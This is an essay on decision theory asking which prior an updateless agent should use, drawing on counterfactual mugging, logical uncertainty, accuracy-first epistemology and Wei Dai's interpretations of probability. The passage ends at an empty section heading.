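# What Prior Should an Updateless Agent Use? Normative Ideals for a Decision-Theoretic Prior

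## How an updateless agent uses its prior

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. On the standard account, it assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by probability. A rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

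An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking account of any observation. When an agent updates on an observation, it replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what it has seen. For example, someone who thought a coin equally likely to land heads or tails, and then updates on seeing tails, gives tails a probability of 1 and ignores the possibility that it landed heads in every later decision.

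Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an agent that does not update its prior on what it observes. His proposal later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. An updateless agent chooses the complete plan of action that looks best by its prior and keeps to it whatever it later observes. Its choices therefore depend on its prior much more than an ordinary agent's do, and decision theorists have no agreed standard for which prior it ought to have.

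### The rule

A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Write π for a policy, w for a possible world, P(w) for the prior probability of that world, and U(w, π) for the utility the agent gets in that world if it follows π. An updateless agent

chooses the policy π that maximises Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all the worlds in the prior. Observations enter only through π. The agent still responds to what it sees, because a good policy may assign one action to rain and another to sunshine. But what it sees never alters the weights P(w) by which it ranked the policies.

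In most everyday decisions, an updateless agent does the same thing as an updating agent, because the payoff in each world depends only on how the agent acts on the observations it actually makes there. The expected payoff then splits into separate terms, one per observation, and the agent can maximise each term on its own. If the observation is "tails", updating would divide the weight of every tails world by the same number, P(tails), which doesn't change the ranking of actions.

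Dai gave an example with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, scoring points for accuracy. The best policy is to answer with the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that updates would give the same answers, though this agent has no instruction to update.

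A branch is one of the ways things could have gone according to the prior. The two kinds of agent choose differently when there is cross-branch dependence, meaning that the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses the same amounts and assumes, as the calculations below do, that each additional dollar is equally valuable to you.

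Only one decision is open, so there are two policies to compare. Let p be the prior probability of heads.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value by the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 10,000p − 100(1 − p) |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | 0 |

At p = 1/2, paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays. Paying beats refusing whenever 10,000p > 100(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/101. The agent would therefore pay even if its prior gave heads a probability of 1/100, which is just above the threshold.

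An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of 0. It then values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses. But if the same agent had known about the game before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. The updating agent would sign this contract before the toss and regret it after tails. Advocates of UDT see this conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences as a reason against updating. Their opponents find it absurd to pay for a benefit that one already knows will never come.

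Omega need not be a perfect predictor. Suppose he is right with probability q whether or not you would pay. With a fair coin, paying has the higher expected value whenever (2q − 1) × 10,000 > 100, which means his accuracy must be above 50.5 per cent.

The coin is also not the only thing the prior has to weigh. In the comments under Nesov's post a reader introduced No-mega, a being just as trustworthy as Omega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* Omega. Suppose you will meet one or the other, No-mega with probability r. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − r) and a policy of refusing him is worth 10,000r, so paying wins only if r is below about 0.33. (The commenter who first did this sum put a higher cost on paying and got 9/29, about 0.31.)

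Another commenter objected that once Omega has appeared, the chance that Omega exists is about 1 and No-mega hardly matters. An updateless agent cannot use that argument, because Omega's arrival is one more observation. If its prior gave No-mega more than about half the weight it gave Omega, it will refuse to pay Omega even after meeting him. A defender of paying answered that a sensible prior gives far less weight to meeting Omega while a No-mega secretly watches than to meeting Omega at all. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about which prior is sensible, which the decision rule does not determine.

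### Why the original weights matter more

Bayesians often answer the worry that priors are arbitrary by saying that evidence tends to wash out the differences between them. Suppose one person starts out 90 per cent confident in a hypothesis and another 10 per cent confident, and each new observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Every observation then doubles both people's odds. After ten observations, the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, and the two people are about 99.99 and 99.1 per cent confident. They will now act alike in nearly any decision that depends on the hypothesis. A poor prior is therefore only a temporary handicap, provided that it gives the hypothesis some weight and the evidence distinguishes the hypothesis from its rivals.

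Suppose two updateless agents face Omega, one with a prior of 50 per cent for heads and the other with a prior of 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold of 1/101. Both see the coin land tails, and they agree on all the other facts they observe. The first pays because, by its prior, the policy is worth $4,950. The second refuses because, by its prior, the policy is worth $50 − $99.50, a loss of $49.50. No later observation will resolve their disagreement, which is about how much weight to give a branch that both know did not happen. The first agent will keep paying even if, as in a variant by Demski, Omega returns every week with the same request about the same toss.

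A reader who replied to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that this problem is peculiar to UDT. The reader pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian with a high prior that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples would avoid apples all her life. Updating cannot protect her against a hypothesis that makes no difference to anything she can observe before it matters, but it does protect her against hypotheses that her evidence has refuted. If the hypothesis had also predicted a sign from God by her thirtieth birthday and no sign came, she could update and eat apples. An updateless agent must still give full weight to a branch it has seen fail to happen, wherever the payoff in that branch depends on what it does in this one. Both kinds of agent are therefore vulnerable to errors in some part of their priors, but for the updateless agent that part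 is larger and does not shrink with experience.

### Coins and digits of pi

Uncertainty about a coin toss is empirical, because the agent does not know which possible world is the actual one and cannot find out just by thinking. Logical uncertainty concerns mathematical or computational facts that follow from what the agent already knows. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's follow-up from September 2009, uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi as an example. Anyone who knows the definition of pi has enough information to work out that the digit is 8. Someone who has not done the calculation may still reasonably give "even" and "odd" a probability of one half each, and might accept a bet at those odds.

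Nesov wanted to rerun the mugging with the 10,000th digit of pi in place of the coin. Heads and tails are both coherent possibilities, but the supposition that the digit is odd contradicts arithmetic, so a prior consistent with every consequence of arithmetic would give it zero probability. If the updateless agent is to treat the digit as it treats the coin, its prior must include some mathematical ignorance, and someone has to decide how much.

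Uncertainty about logical facts is hard to avoid even in problems that mention no mathematics. Dai modelled possible worlds as computer programs, some of which call the agent's own decision procedure. To compare policies, the agent must judge how each program would run under each policy. The program's text already determines the answer, but the agent may not be able to work it out. Dai assigned this judgment to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left its workings as an open problem.

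McAllister's short formal note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* represents this intuition as a function M. For each policy, M assigns a probability to every combination of ways the listed programs might run. The agent computes the expected utility of every policy once, before any input arrives, and afterwards only looks up the answer. The definition requires only that M's probabilities sum to one.

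In this version, the agent needs both weights across the candidate programs and probabilities for what each program does under each policy. The weights are P(w) in the formula above. The probabilities are used to calculate U(w, π), which is now itself an expected value. Dai treated the weights as part of the agent's preferences, meaning that they describe what it cares about.

### Two routes to the same rule

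According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov's counterfactual mugging appeared on 19 March 2009 and Dai's post on 13 August. Dai presented his theory as a synthesis of ideas already circulating on LessWrong and some of his own. His first version used the prior to score single actions. In 2010 he changed it to score whole policies, because agents using the first version could fail to coordinate with themselves.

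Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If the agent evaluates one action at a time, it may take the $10 because it suspects it would have done so after the other result. An agent that compares whole policies sees that taking the $20 either way is best.

Academic philosophers arrived separately at much the same rule. Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) responds to cases described by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster if they cannot commit themselves in advance. In one, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before. Every slice is worth having by itself, so if Eve decides slice by slice she takes them all, but by taking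 infinitely many she loses far more than the whole apple is worth.

Arntzenius and his co-authors held that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself and does not count against the theory. Meacham disagreed, partly because one can write down a rule that avoids the trouble without any binding. His "cohesive" rule has the agent perform the act that belongs to the best comprehensive strategy, where a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy CS is

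CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i).

Here iu stands for the agent's initial utilities and ic for its initial credences, or degrees of belief. ic(w_i : CS) is the initial credence in world w_i on the supposition that the agent follows CS. This is very nearly UDT, with "comprehensive strategy" in place of "policy" and "initial credences" in place of "prior". A draft of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, about three months before Dai's post, and the published paper cites none of the online discussion.

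Meacham's proposal depends on what "initial credences" means, which he discusses in a long footnote. Taken literally, the phrase refers to the first credences the agent ever had. He is uncomfortable with this reading because it seems arbitrary to defer to one's first opinions over, say, one's last. He prefers ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions a related suggestion from Dennis Whitcomb, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Both options avoid the arbitrariness by appealing to what the agent ought to believe or what an ideal subject would believe, but Meacham doesn't explain what makes a set of credences ideal. He remarks only that objective Bayesians will expect a single ur-prior for everyone and that subjective Bayesians will let it vary from agent to agent.

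He also considered an agent who does not know what its initial credences were. It can average over the candidates, weighting each by the probability it *now* assigns to having started with that one. Present evidence then affects which prior the agent uses, even though the agent still ranks strategies by initial credences.

Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences. He replied that this begs the question if "reasonable" already means "what standard decision theory prescribes". The reply seems right. It shows that the objector has no neutral basis for the complaint, but it doesn't settle what the agent's initial credences should be.

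### Where do the probabilities come from?

Shortly before Dai's post appeared, the LessWrong contributor MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asked people who were already willing to pay Omega, "where did the 0.5s come from in your calculation?" In Nesov's story, they come from Omega's statement that the coin was fair.

MBlume replaced the coin with an urn that holds one marble, red or blue. Omega pays you 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red and asks you for 1,000 if it is blue. Because the stakes are equal, the threshold for paying is a prior probability of one half that the marble is red, so a small difference in the prior can change the decision. Suppose you have spent years investigating the marble, and your estimate has risen and fallen. A prediction market you didn't know about has been following the same question, and Omega has looked and seen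 that the marble is blue.

One commenter's natural answer, to use all the information available, makes the agent refuse, because that information includes the fact that the marble is blue. To get the updateless answer, the agent must use an estimate from before it learned the color. That could be this morning's estimate, last year's, or the one it had before it ever heard of urns, and these may fall on different sides of one half. The agent can't rank policies by the prior until someone specifies which probabilities are the prior.

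This is easy to miss in thought experiments because whoever writes the problem supplies the prior. In the discussion thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one participant observed that a real agent would presumably have a prior that gives weight to a very wide range of worlds. The participant's example was the universal prior, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can generate. Such an agent pays Omega only if its prior assigns more probability to muggers than to anti-muggers like No-mega.

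Demski adds that even the textbook case takes more work than it appears to. The story opens with Omega telling you that the coin has landed tails. If someone took that description at face value and gave UDT a prior with probability 1 on tails, the agent would keep its $100. Readers get the expected answer by implicitly going back to a time before the toss, treating "tails" as an observation and "the coin is fair" as part of the prior. For a real agent, nobody has specified which beliefs belong in the prior and which are observations, or what probabilities the prior should assign. Demski asks "How did the agent get the correct prior?", which presupposes that a correct prior exists.

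## Why coherence, accuracy and resemblance to real reasoning do not pick out a prior

Philosophers have several tests for whether a set of probabilities is good. The best known are coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability, and accuracy, which means closeness to the truth. Another is resemblance to how good reasoners actually think. These tests are useful for other purposes, but they do not determine which prior an updateless agent should use.

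### Coherence

An agent's probabilities are coherent if none is negative, anything certain has a probability of 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's "Dutch book" argument generalises this example to show that people expose themselves to a sure loss if and only if their probabilities break these rules.

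*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) describes a second argument, due to James Joyce, that doesn't mention money. It uses a measure of inaccuracy, such as the squared-error or Brier score. If you give a proposition probability x, your penalty is (1 − x)² if it is true and x² if it is false. The person with 0.6 for both heads and tails has a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 however the coin lands. With 0.5 for both, her total would be 0.50 either way, so her probabilities are less accurate in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* applies the same kind of argument to plain belief. If a false belief loses more points than a true one gains, believing two incompatible propositions gives a negative total whatever the facts are, and suspending judgment on both is better.

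Neither argument helps to choose between two priors that are both coherent. Probabilities for heads and tails of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, but so are 0.005 and 0.995, or 0 and 1. An updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging if its prior for heads is above 1/101, and coherence allows priors above and below that. *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* notes that avoiding sure loss may be too weak a standard, because it counts anyone with probabilistic beliefs as rational regardless of the evidence and the truth. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning", however one defines it, either leaves a very wide range of beliefs rational or brings in substantive assumptions of its own. They think other principles are also needed, such as a preference for simple hypotheses.

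By contrast, coherence is too restrictive about mathematical facts. Read strictly, it permits only one prior over them, which is certain of every digit of pi, but an updateless agent needs some mathematical ignorance. Allowing that ignorance means relaxing the coherence axioms, which don't specify how far to relax them.

### Accuracy judged by the facts

*A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) sets out the principles of accuracy-first epistemology, the view that all norms of rational belief come from the effective pursuit of accuracy. On this view, the ideal credences are omniscient, meaning 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. Other credences are better the closer they are to these.

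Omega's coin landed tails, so a prior that gives heads probability x has a penalty of x², which is lowest at x = 0. An agent with that prior refuses to pay. An agent with a slightly less accurate prior also refuses, as long as x is below 1/101, where the penalty is about 0.0001.

The same thing happens in any problem. If the prior gives the actual world probability 1, the sum Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π) has only one nonzero term, and the agent picks whichever policy does best in that world. Payoffs in other branches have no weight, so cross-branch dependence cannot affect the choice. The agent still follows the updateless rule, but it behaves like a fully informed agent that updates.

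Making an agent's prior always match the facts would cost it money on average, even if someone could arrange it. Such an agent would be certain of heads when the coin lands heads and certain of tails when it lands tails. After heads, Omega works out what the agent would have done after tails. It would have been certain of tails and refused to pay, so Omega gives it nothing. This agent gets $0 either way, while an agent with a prior of one half gets $10,000 after heads and loses $100 after tails. Anyone who thinks the coin is fair would rather build the second agent, even though its prior is less accurate.

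A defender of accuracy might prefer to score priors over many tosses. If half the tosses land heads, a constant prior of x has an average penalty of ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is lowest at x = ½, so the agent pays. But someone has to decide to group Omega's toss with other tosses of fair coins rather than, say, with tosses that landed tails. In a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski calls a toss fair if he can naturally interpret it as part of a sequence that seems to converge to about half heads, with no other pattern that he could exploit with his limited intelligence. This is a reasonable account of what people mean by a fair coin, but it depends on which groupings seem natural and how clever the observer is, and it's hard to apply to a single marble in an urn.

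### Accuracy judged by expectation

Nobody choosing a prior knows all the facts, so a more practical test is expected accuracy. Let q be the probability of heads according to whoever is doing the judging, and let x be the prior they are assessing. The expected penalty is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on x, and (x − q)² is zero when x = q and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at x = q. Whatever probability the judge starts with, they expect that same probability to be the most accurate.

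Of the two updateless agents who disagreed about Omega, one had a prior of 50 per cent for heads and the other had a prior of 0.5 per cent.

| Who is judging | Expected penalty of the 50% prior | Expected penalty of the 0.5% prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with the 50% prior | 0.250 | 0.495 |
| Agent with the 0.5% prior | 0.250 | 0.005 |

Each agent expects the other's prior to score 0.245 worse than its own on accuracy. The first agent keeps paying and the second keeps refusing, and both can cite expected accuracy in support.

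Comparing priors by how well their holders expect to do just favors confident priors. An agent certain of heads and an agent certain of tails both expect no penalty. So the second agent doesn't have the better case just because it expects a penalty of only 0.005 from its own prior.

Carr reports another way of choosing, proposed by Richard Pettigrew, which is to pick the prior whose worst possible penalty is smallest. For a coin, this is x = ½, which has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while any other value could have a larger one. The proposal selects a single prior and doesn't need a value of q to start from. But in general it gives equal probability to each of the finest possibilities under consideration, so the result depends on which possibilities are listed. The agent refuses to pay Omega if the list contains both Omega and the rival who rewards refusal, with equal weight for each,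 but pays if the rival is left out.

Changing the score doesn't help either. The absolute error, |truth − x|, looks equally natural. Its expected value, q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x, is a straight line in x, lowest at x = 1 if q is above one half and at x = 0 if q is below. So someone who thinks heads 60 per cent likely would expect to be more accurate by becoming certain of heads. Levinstein gives an odder case, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. Giving each colour probability 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, whereas giving each colour probability 0 has a total of 1, whichever ball is drawn.

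A score is strictly proper if every coherent agent expects its own probabilities to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper and absolute error is not. Nearly all the arguments in accuracy-first epistemology need a strictly proper score. Under such a score, expected accuracy cannot decide between coherent priors, because an agent with any coherent prior expects that prior to be the most accurate.

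### Levinstein's result

Levinstein derives strict propriety, which can look like a technical convenience, from the practical value of having good probabilities. He thinks that reflecting on the idea of accuracy alone does little to justify it.

In his example, Alice is deciding whether to bring an umbrella. If she brings it, her payoff is −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it, her payoff is −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Bringing it has the higher expected utility when her probability of rain is above 2/5. Any two probabilities above 2/5 lead to the same action, so they are worth the same to her in this decision.

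But Alice usually doesn't know in advance which decisions she will face. Each choice between two options that depends on whether some proposition is true has a cut-off t, which is 2/5 in the umbrella case, and some amount at stake. Let m(t) measure how likely she thinks she is to face decisions with cut-off t, multiplied by the stakes she expects in them. If the proposition is true, a credence of x costs her something in decisions whose cut-off is above x, because she wrongly fails to act on it. If the proposition is false, it costs her something in decisions whose cut-off is below x. Using a theorem of Mark Schervish, Levinstein adds up these losses:

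- expected loss if the proposition is true: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt
- expected loss if it is false: ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt

The two expressions together always form a proper score. The score is strictly proper if m(t) is positive almost everywhere, which means roughly that Alice doesn't rule out any kind of decision. If she gives every cut-off the same importance, so that m(t) is a constant c, the integrals come to (c/2)(1 − x)² and (c/2)x². This is the squared-error score again, now interpreted in terms of Alice's decisions.

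The mugging fits this framework if we treat it as a choice between policies, with a cut-off of 1/101. The theorem implies that an agent on either side of the cut-off will expect to lose by switching to the other, but it does not determine which side a prior should be on.

The result also depends on assumptions that can fail in problems for updateless agents. Levinstein considers only cases in which neither the agent's acts nor its credences affect the probability of the event, and he assumes that the agent's beliefs do not themselves make outcomes better or worse. If a being paid people for having a particular prior, that prior would be valuable even if it were inaccurate.

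### Demski's reply

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a dialogue between Demski and an imaginary opponent who defends standard UDT. The opponent, citing Levinstein, says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because by the agent's own calculations its beliefs are the most valuable ones to have.

Demski replies that this is true only of rival beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can expect Bob to be more accurate than she is, for instance because he is better informed, as long as she doesn't know exactly what he believes. She can expect the same of her future self.

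Levinstein's paper also makes this point, and the following example is adapted from one of his. Alice thinks her team has a ¾ probability of winning if Jake pitches and ¼ if he doesn't. She thinks Jake is as likely to pitch as not, so her overall probability of a win is ½ and her expected penalty is 0.25. Bob knows who is pitching but otherwise agrees with her. His probability is therefore either ¾ or ¼, and in both cases his expected penalty is ¾ × (¼)² + ¼ × (¾)² = 0.1875. Alice would rather make decisions with Bob's probability than with her own. But if someone offered her ¾ or ¼ without saying that it was Bob's probability, she would expect it to do worse than ½, with a penalty of 0.3125.

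The opponent accepts this but thinks it changes nothing. Alice's trust in Bob has a standard formal expression, the reflection principle, which *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* writes as

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

Alice's probability for X, given that Bob's is y, is also y. So when she learns what Bob thinks, she will use the information automatically, and she needs no separate procedure for changing her prior.

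This is a good answer for an agent that updates. For an updateless agent, Bob's opinion is another observation. Its policy can respond to what Bob says, but it still ranks policies by the weights it had before he spoke. Demski's own response is that to consider every way Bob's beliefs might turn out, Alice's beliefs must contain a model of his, which may be impossible if his are as large as hers or larger. He worries, though, that if limited computing power were the whole objection, readers would still see UDT as a perfect ideal that real agents can only approximate.

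Demski's reply defeats the claim that an agent must think its own prior is the best one, but it leaves open what would make another prior better. Alice defers to Bob because she believes, based on her own prior, that he knows who is pitching, so her judgment still depends on the prior whose merits are in question. Bob's only advantage is that he has more information. An agent that took this advantage as far as possible would have the omniscient prior and would refuse to pay Omega.

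Carr discusses a result by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that supports the same conclusion. They compared plans for what to believe, where a plan specifies the credences to adopt after each thing the agent might learn. They proved that updating on all the evidence is the plan with the highest expected accuracy by the agent's present credences. For Omega's coin, the plan "probability 1 for heads after heads, 0 after tails" has an expected penalty of zero, against 0.25 for staying at ½. If expected accuracy settled which weights an agent should use in decisions, then by its own prior the agent should use the updated ones. A defender of UDT can accept that the agent should be certain of tails when asked how the coin landed. But then the weights it uses to rank policies serve a different purpose from its beliefs about the coin, and need a different justification.

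Philosophers also disagree about how much strict propriety proves in the ordinary case. In *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, Ye argues that changing one's prior without new evidence can be rational even if epistemic decisions should maximise expected accuracy by a strictly proper measure. Carr argues that accuracy-first epistemology has no room for a rational agent who is unsure which priors are rational, because an ideally rational agent knows the right measure of accuracy and the right decision rule, and can deduce from them which priors are permissible. Carr suggests that the theory may be unable to accommodate this uncertainty, and that this might even show it to be untenable. Anyone who wonders which prior an updateless agent should have is uncertain in this way.

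### Copying good reasoners

A formal model of people who reason well succeeds as a description if it matches how they reason. Logical induction, for example, is an algorithm that gives mathematical claims probabilities before anyone has proved them, which mathematicians also do informally. But matching these reasoners doesn't explain why an agent *ought* to reason as they do, especially where they reason badly.

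We can idealise the model by keeping what the reasoners do well and removing their mistakes only if we already know which are the mistakes. An example from Carr, who uses it for another purpose, illustrates the problem. Jane has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone almost certainly put agnosticillin in her tea. This imaginary drug tends to make people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and they cannot detect the effect by introspection. In fact nobody drugged her, and 0.5 is the right credence. A descriptive model of Jane would contain 0.5 whether it came from good judgment or from the drug. To correct the model, we would first have to know what credence her evidence supports, which is what we hoped to learn by studying good reasoners.

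Some features of real reasoning are clearly mistakes, such as a gambler's expectation of tails because a fair coin has just landed heads five times. Others are harder to classify. Scientists tend to give more credence to simple laws than to complicated ones that fit the data equally well, which could be good judgment or merely habit. Ignorance of the digits of pi is also hard to classify, because an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would have none, but an updateless agent needs some.

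If idealising means giving the reasoner more information, more time to think and fewer errors, the process ends with omniscient credences, and updatelessness disappears again. To avoid this, we have to stop idealising earlier, but a description of how people reason doesn't determine where.

The success of good reasoners is not direct evidence that an updateless agent should copy them in deciding how much weight to put on a branch that didn't happen. They succeeded with updated beliefs in the branch that did happen, and nobody in this branch sees the results from the other one.

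Demski's opponent suggests something close to this standard, that an imagined machine running UDT on behalf of humans should have exactly our prior. A much broader prior would make the machine sacrifice things we value for worlds we don't believe in, and one that already contained too much information might make it miss trades we would happily endorse. This describes well what a good prior should avoid. Demski answers that we aren't certain what our prior is, or more precisely, that we seem to be uncertain about which beliefs we endorse as the right ones to have. Studying how we actually reason could provide evidence about which beliefs we endorse, but it couldn't settle the question.

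### A standard "beyond mere accuracy"

The opponent insists that UDT departs from the best action within a branch only when it has a good reason. Demski agrees, provided one trusts the prior. A reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior, and in thought experiments we assume the prior's quality as part of the problem.

People who discuss counterfactual mugging take it for granted that one half is the *correct* prior to give the agent. Demski thinks this is hard to square with the view that probabilities are entirely subjective. On that view, no coin is really fair, because it will land one way or the other and odds of 50–50 describe only somebody's uncertainty. In August 2024 he concluded that asking which prior to use with UDT creates a need for "a normative standard on probability distributions beyond mere accuracy".

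This seems right about what is missing, but it doesn't establish that such a standard exists. A subjectivist could say that each agent has the prior it has, and that people who imagine the mugging are only reporting their own priors.

Demski also observes that nobody has explained how to turn a described problem into a prior. He contrasts the mugging with Newcomb's problem, in which Omega offers you a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if he predicted that you would leave the open one. The prior for Newcomb's problem can be a direct probabilistic version of the story, whereas the prior for the mugging has to leave out the result of the toss.

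No simple rule separates the two cases. People who tell these stories often add that Omega has publicly made predictions for years without an error. The agent learned about this record from evidence, just as it learned about the coin. Yet if the prior leaves out the record as well, the agent may have no reason to pay. Demski considers this extrapolation from a problem to a prior extremely important, and says that one way to state his essay's main point is that we need to study it.

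*Towards a New Decision Theory* left a similar gap in 2009. Dai needed to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about computer programs, and he listed how to do so faithfully as an open problem. He counted the weights on programs among the agent's preferences, so choosing a prior is part of that problem.

### What a standard would have to achieve

The failures described above suggest some requirements for a prior, and so do other difficulties. According to Demski, agents need broad priors to learn which world they are in, but strange hypotheses in a broad prior can stop an updateless agent from acting on what it has learned. He also knows of no theorem showing that an agent using UDT would choose to keep using it. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists game theory among the open problems for UDT. In the comments, Vanessa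 Kosoy, who works on a related theory of learning agents, argued that no prior is best in every situation, because different priors do better against different opponents. Dai replied that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be "subjective/arbitrary".

The following list is a synthesis. None of these sources states it as a whole, and some of their authors would reject individual items. Demski, for instance, doesn't fully endorse his own conditions on learning as requirements of rationality. A normative ideal for an updateless agent's prior should meet these requirements:

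- It narrows the choice much further than coherence does.
- Its justification does not presuppose the prior it selects.
- It selects a prior that is ignorant of the right things, such as how Omega's coin landed.
- It covers mathematical facts, including those the agent could work out with more time.
- It permits learning, so that strange hypotheses do not control the agent's behaviour for ever.
- It survives reflection, so that an agent who thinks carefully about its prior would not want to replace it.
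- It serves agents who meet others, including others with different priors.

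## What a correct prior would be correct about

Once everyone knows that Omega's coin landed tails, it is not clear what a prior for the coin could be correct about. Some people think there is a fact about how much weight the heads branch deserves. Others think the weight expresses the agent's values, or that each agent simply has the prior it has.

Four months after proposing UDT, Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, listed four interpretations of the weights that a prior gives to possible worlds, where a world is a complete history of a universe. He had considered or held all four and had an objection to each.

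### Four interpretations

The most familiar interpretation is that only one possible world is real and the prior expresses uncertainty about which one. A prior would then be right if it matched whatever process determined the real world. Dai objects that we have no information about any such process before we observe anything, so we can't say what the probabilities should be. It also seems arbitrary to him that one particular world should be real. He adds that most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive.

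This interpretation fits awkwardly with paying Omega. An agent that sees tails learns that the heads worlds are not real, which settles the question its prior was about. The probability of one half that it still assigns to heads when deciding whether to pay reflects only its earlier uncertainty.

Alternatively, all possible worlds are real and the prior expresses uncertainty about which one you are in. Before you observe anything, you have no reason to think you are in one world rather than another, so a correct prior would presumably weight them equally. Dai points out that this is impossible if there are infinitely many. If there is one world for each whole number, for example, equal weights add up to zero if each weight is zero and to infinity otherwise, but probabilities must add up to 1. A commenter suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous interval, as in calculus. Another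 replied that relabelling the points can make an even spread uneven, so the result depends on the labels.

On this view, an agent that has seen tails knows it is not in a heads world. But someone just like it really does receive $10,000 there. If the agent pays Omega, it presumably does so out of some concern for that other person, since it can't be acting on uncertainty about where it is.

A third possibility is that worlds are real to different degrees, and the prior measures how real each one is. People sometimes call this "measure" or "reality fluid". It would suit UDT well, because finding yourself in a tails world doesn't make the heads worlds any less real, so one half could be the correct weight for heads both before and after the toss. But Dai thinks it seems arbitrary which worlds get to be more real, and we again know nothing in advance about the process that decides. Some commenters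 hoped that quantum mechanics could help, because on its many-worlds interpretation each branch has a natural weight. Those weights allow comparisons between quantum worlds, but they don't cover the infinitely many possible worlds where quantum mechanics is false.

Demski suspects that Bayesians who call their priors subjective sometimes treat them, without noticing, as claims about how common things are in a multiverse rather than as descriptions of their own uncertainty. His example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is someone who first endorses the universal prior as a way of making predictions and ends up believing that a multiverse of all computations exists.

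Finally, all possible worlds might be real, with the weights representing how much the agent cares about each. In the formula for expected utility, probabilities appear only multiplied by utilities, so a weight can represent concern as well as belief. A prior is then correct if it matches the agent's values or, for those who think values can be mistaken, the correct values. Dai admits that caring more about one world than another seems arbitrary, but he thinks this may be less of a problem here because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also mentions a less cheerful view, that we have added another hard problem to those we call "values" and may never solve it.

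He thought the main problem with all four interpretations was arbitrariness, and he leaned towards this last one because arbitrariness is least a problem for it. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but some information can be inferred from any fully specified prior. The universal prior, for example, depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and it is unclear where the information about which machine to use came from.

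One might answer that we do know something before we observe anything, because evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai replied that we can trust a genetic prior only so far as evolution resembles Bayesian updating, in which case evolution needs a prior too, and that one would have to represent total ignorance. (The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a condition on how an agent's prior should fit its beliefs about where the prior came from.)

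Dai's argument is strong against anyone who wants a prior with no content, but weaker against someone who wants a prior that is ignorant of particular things, such as how Omega's coin landed, and is willing to defend the remaining content.

### Caring and wishful thinking

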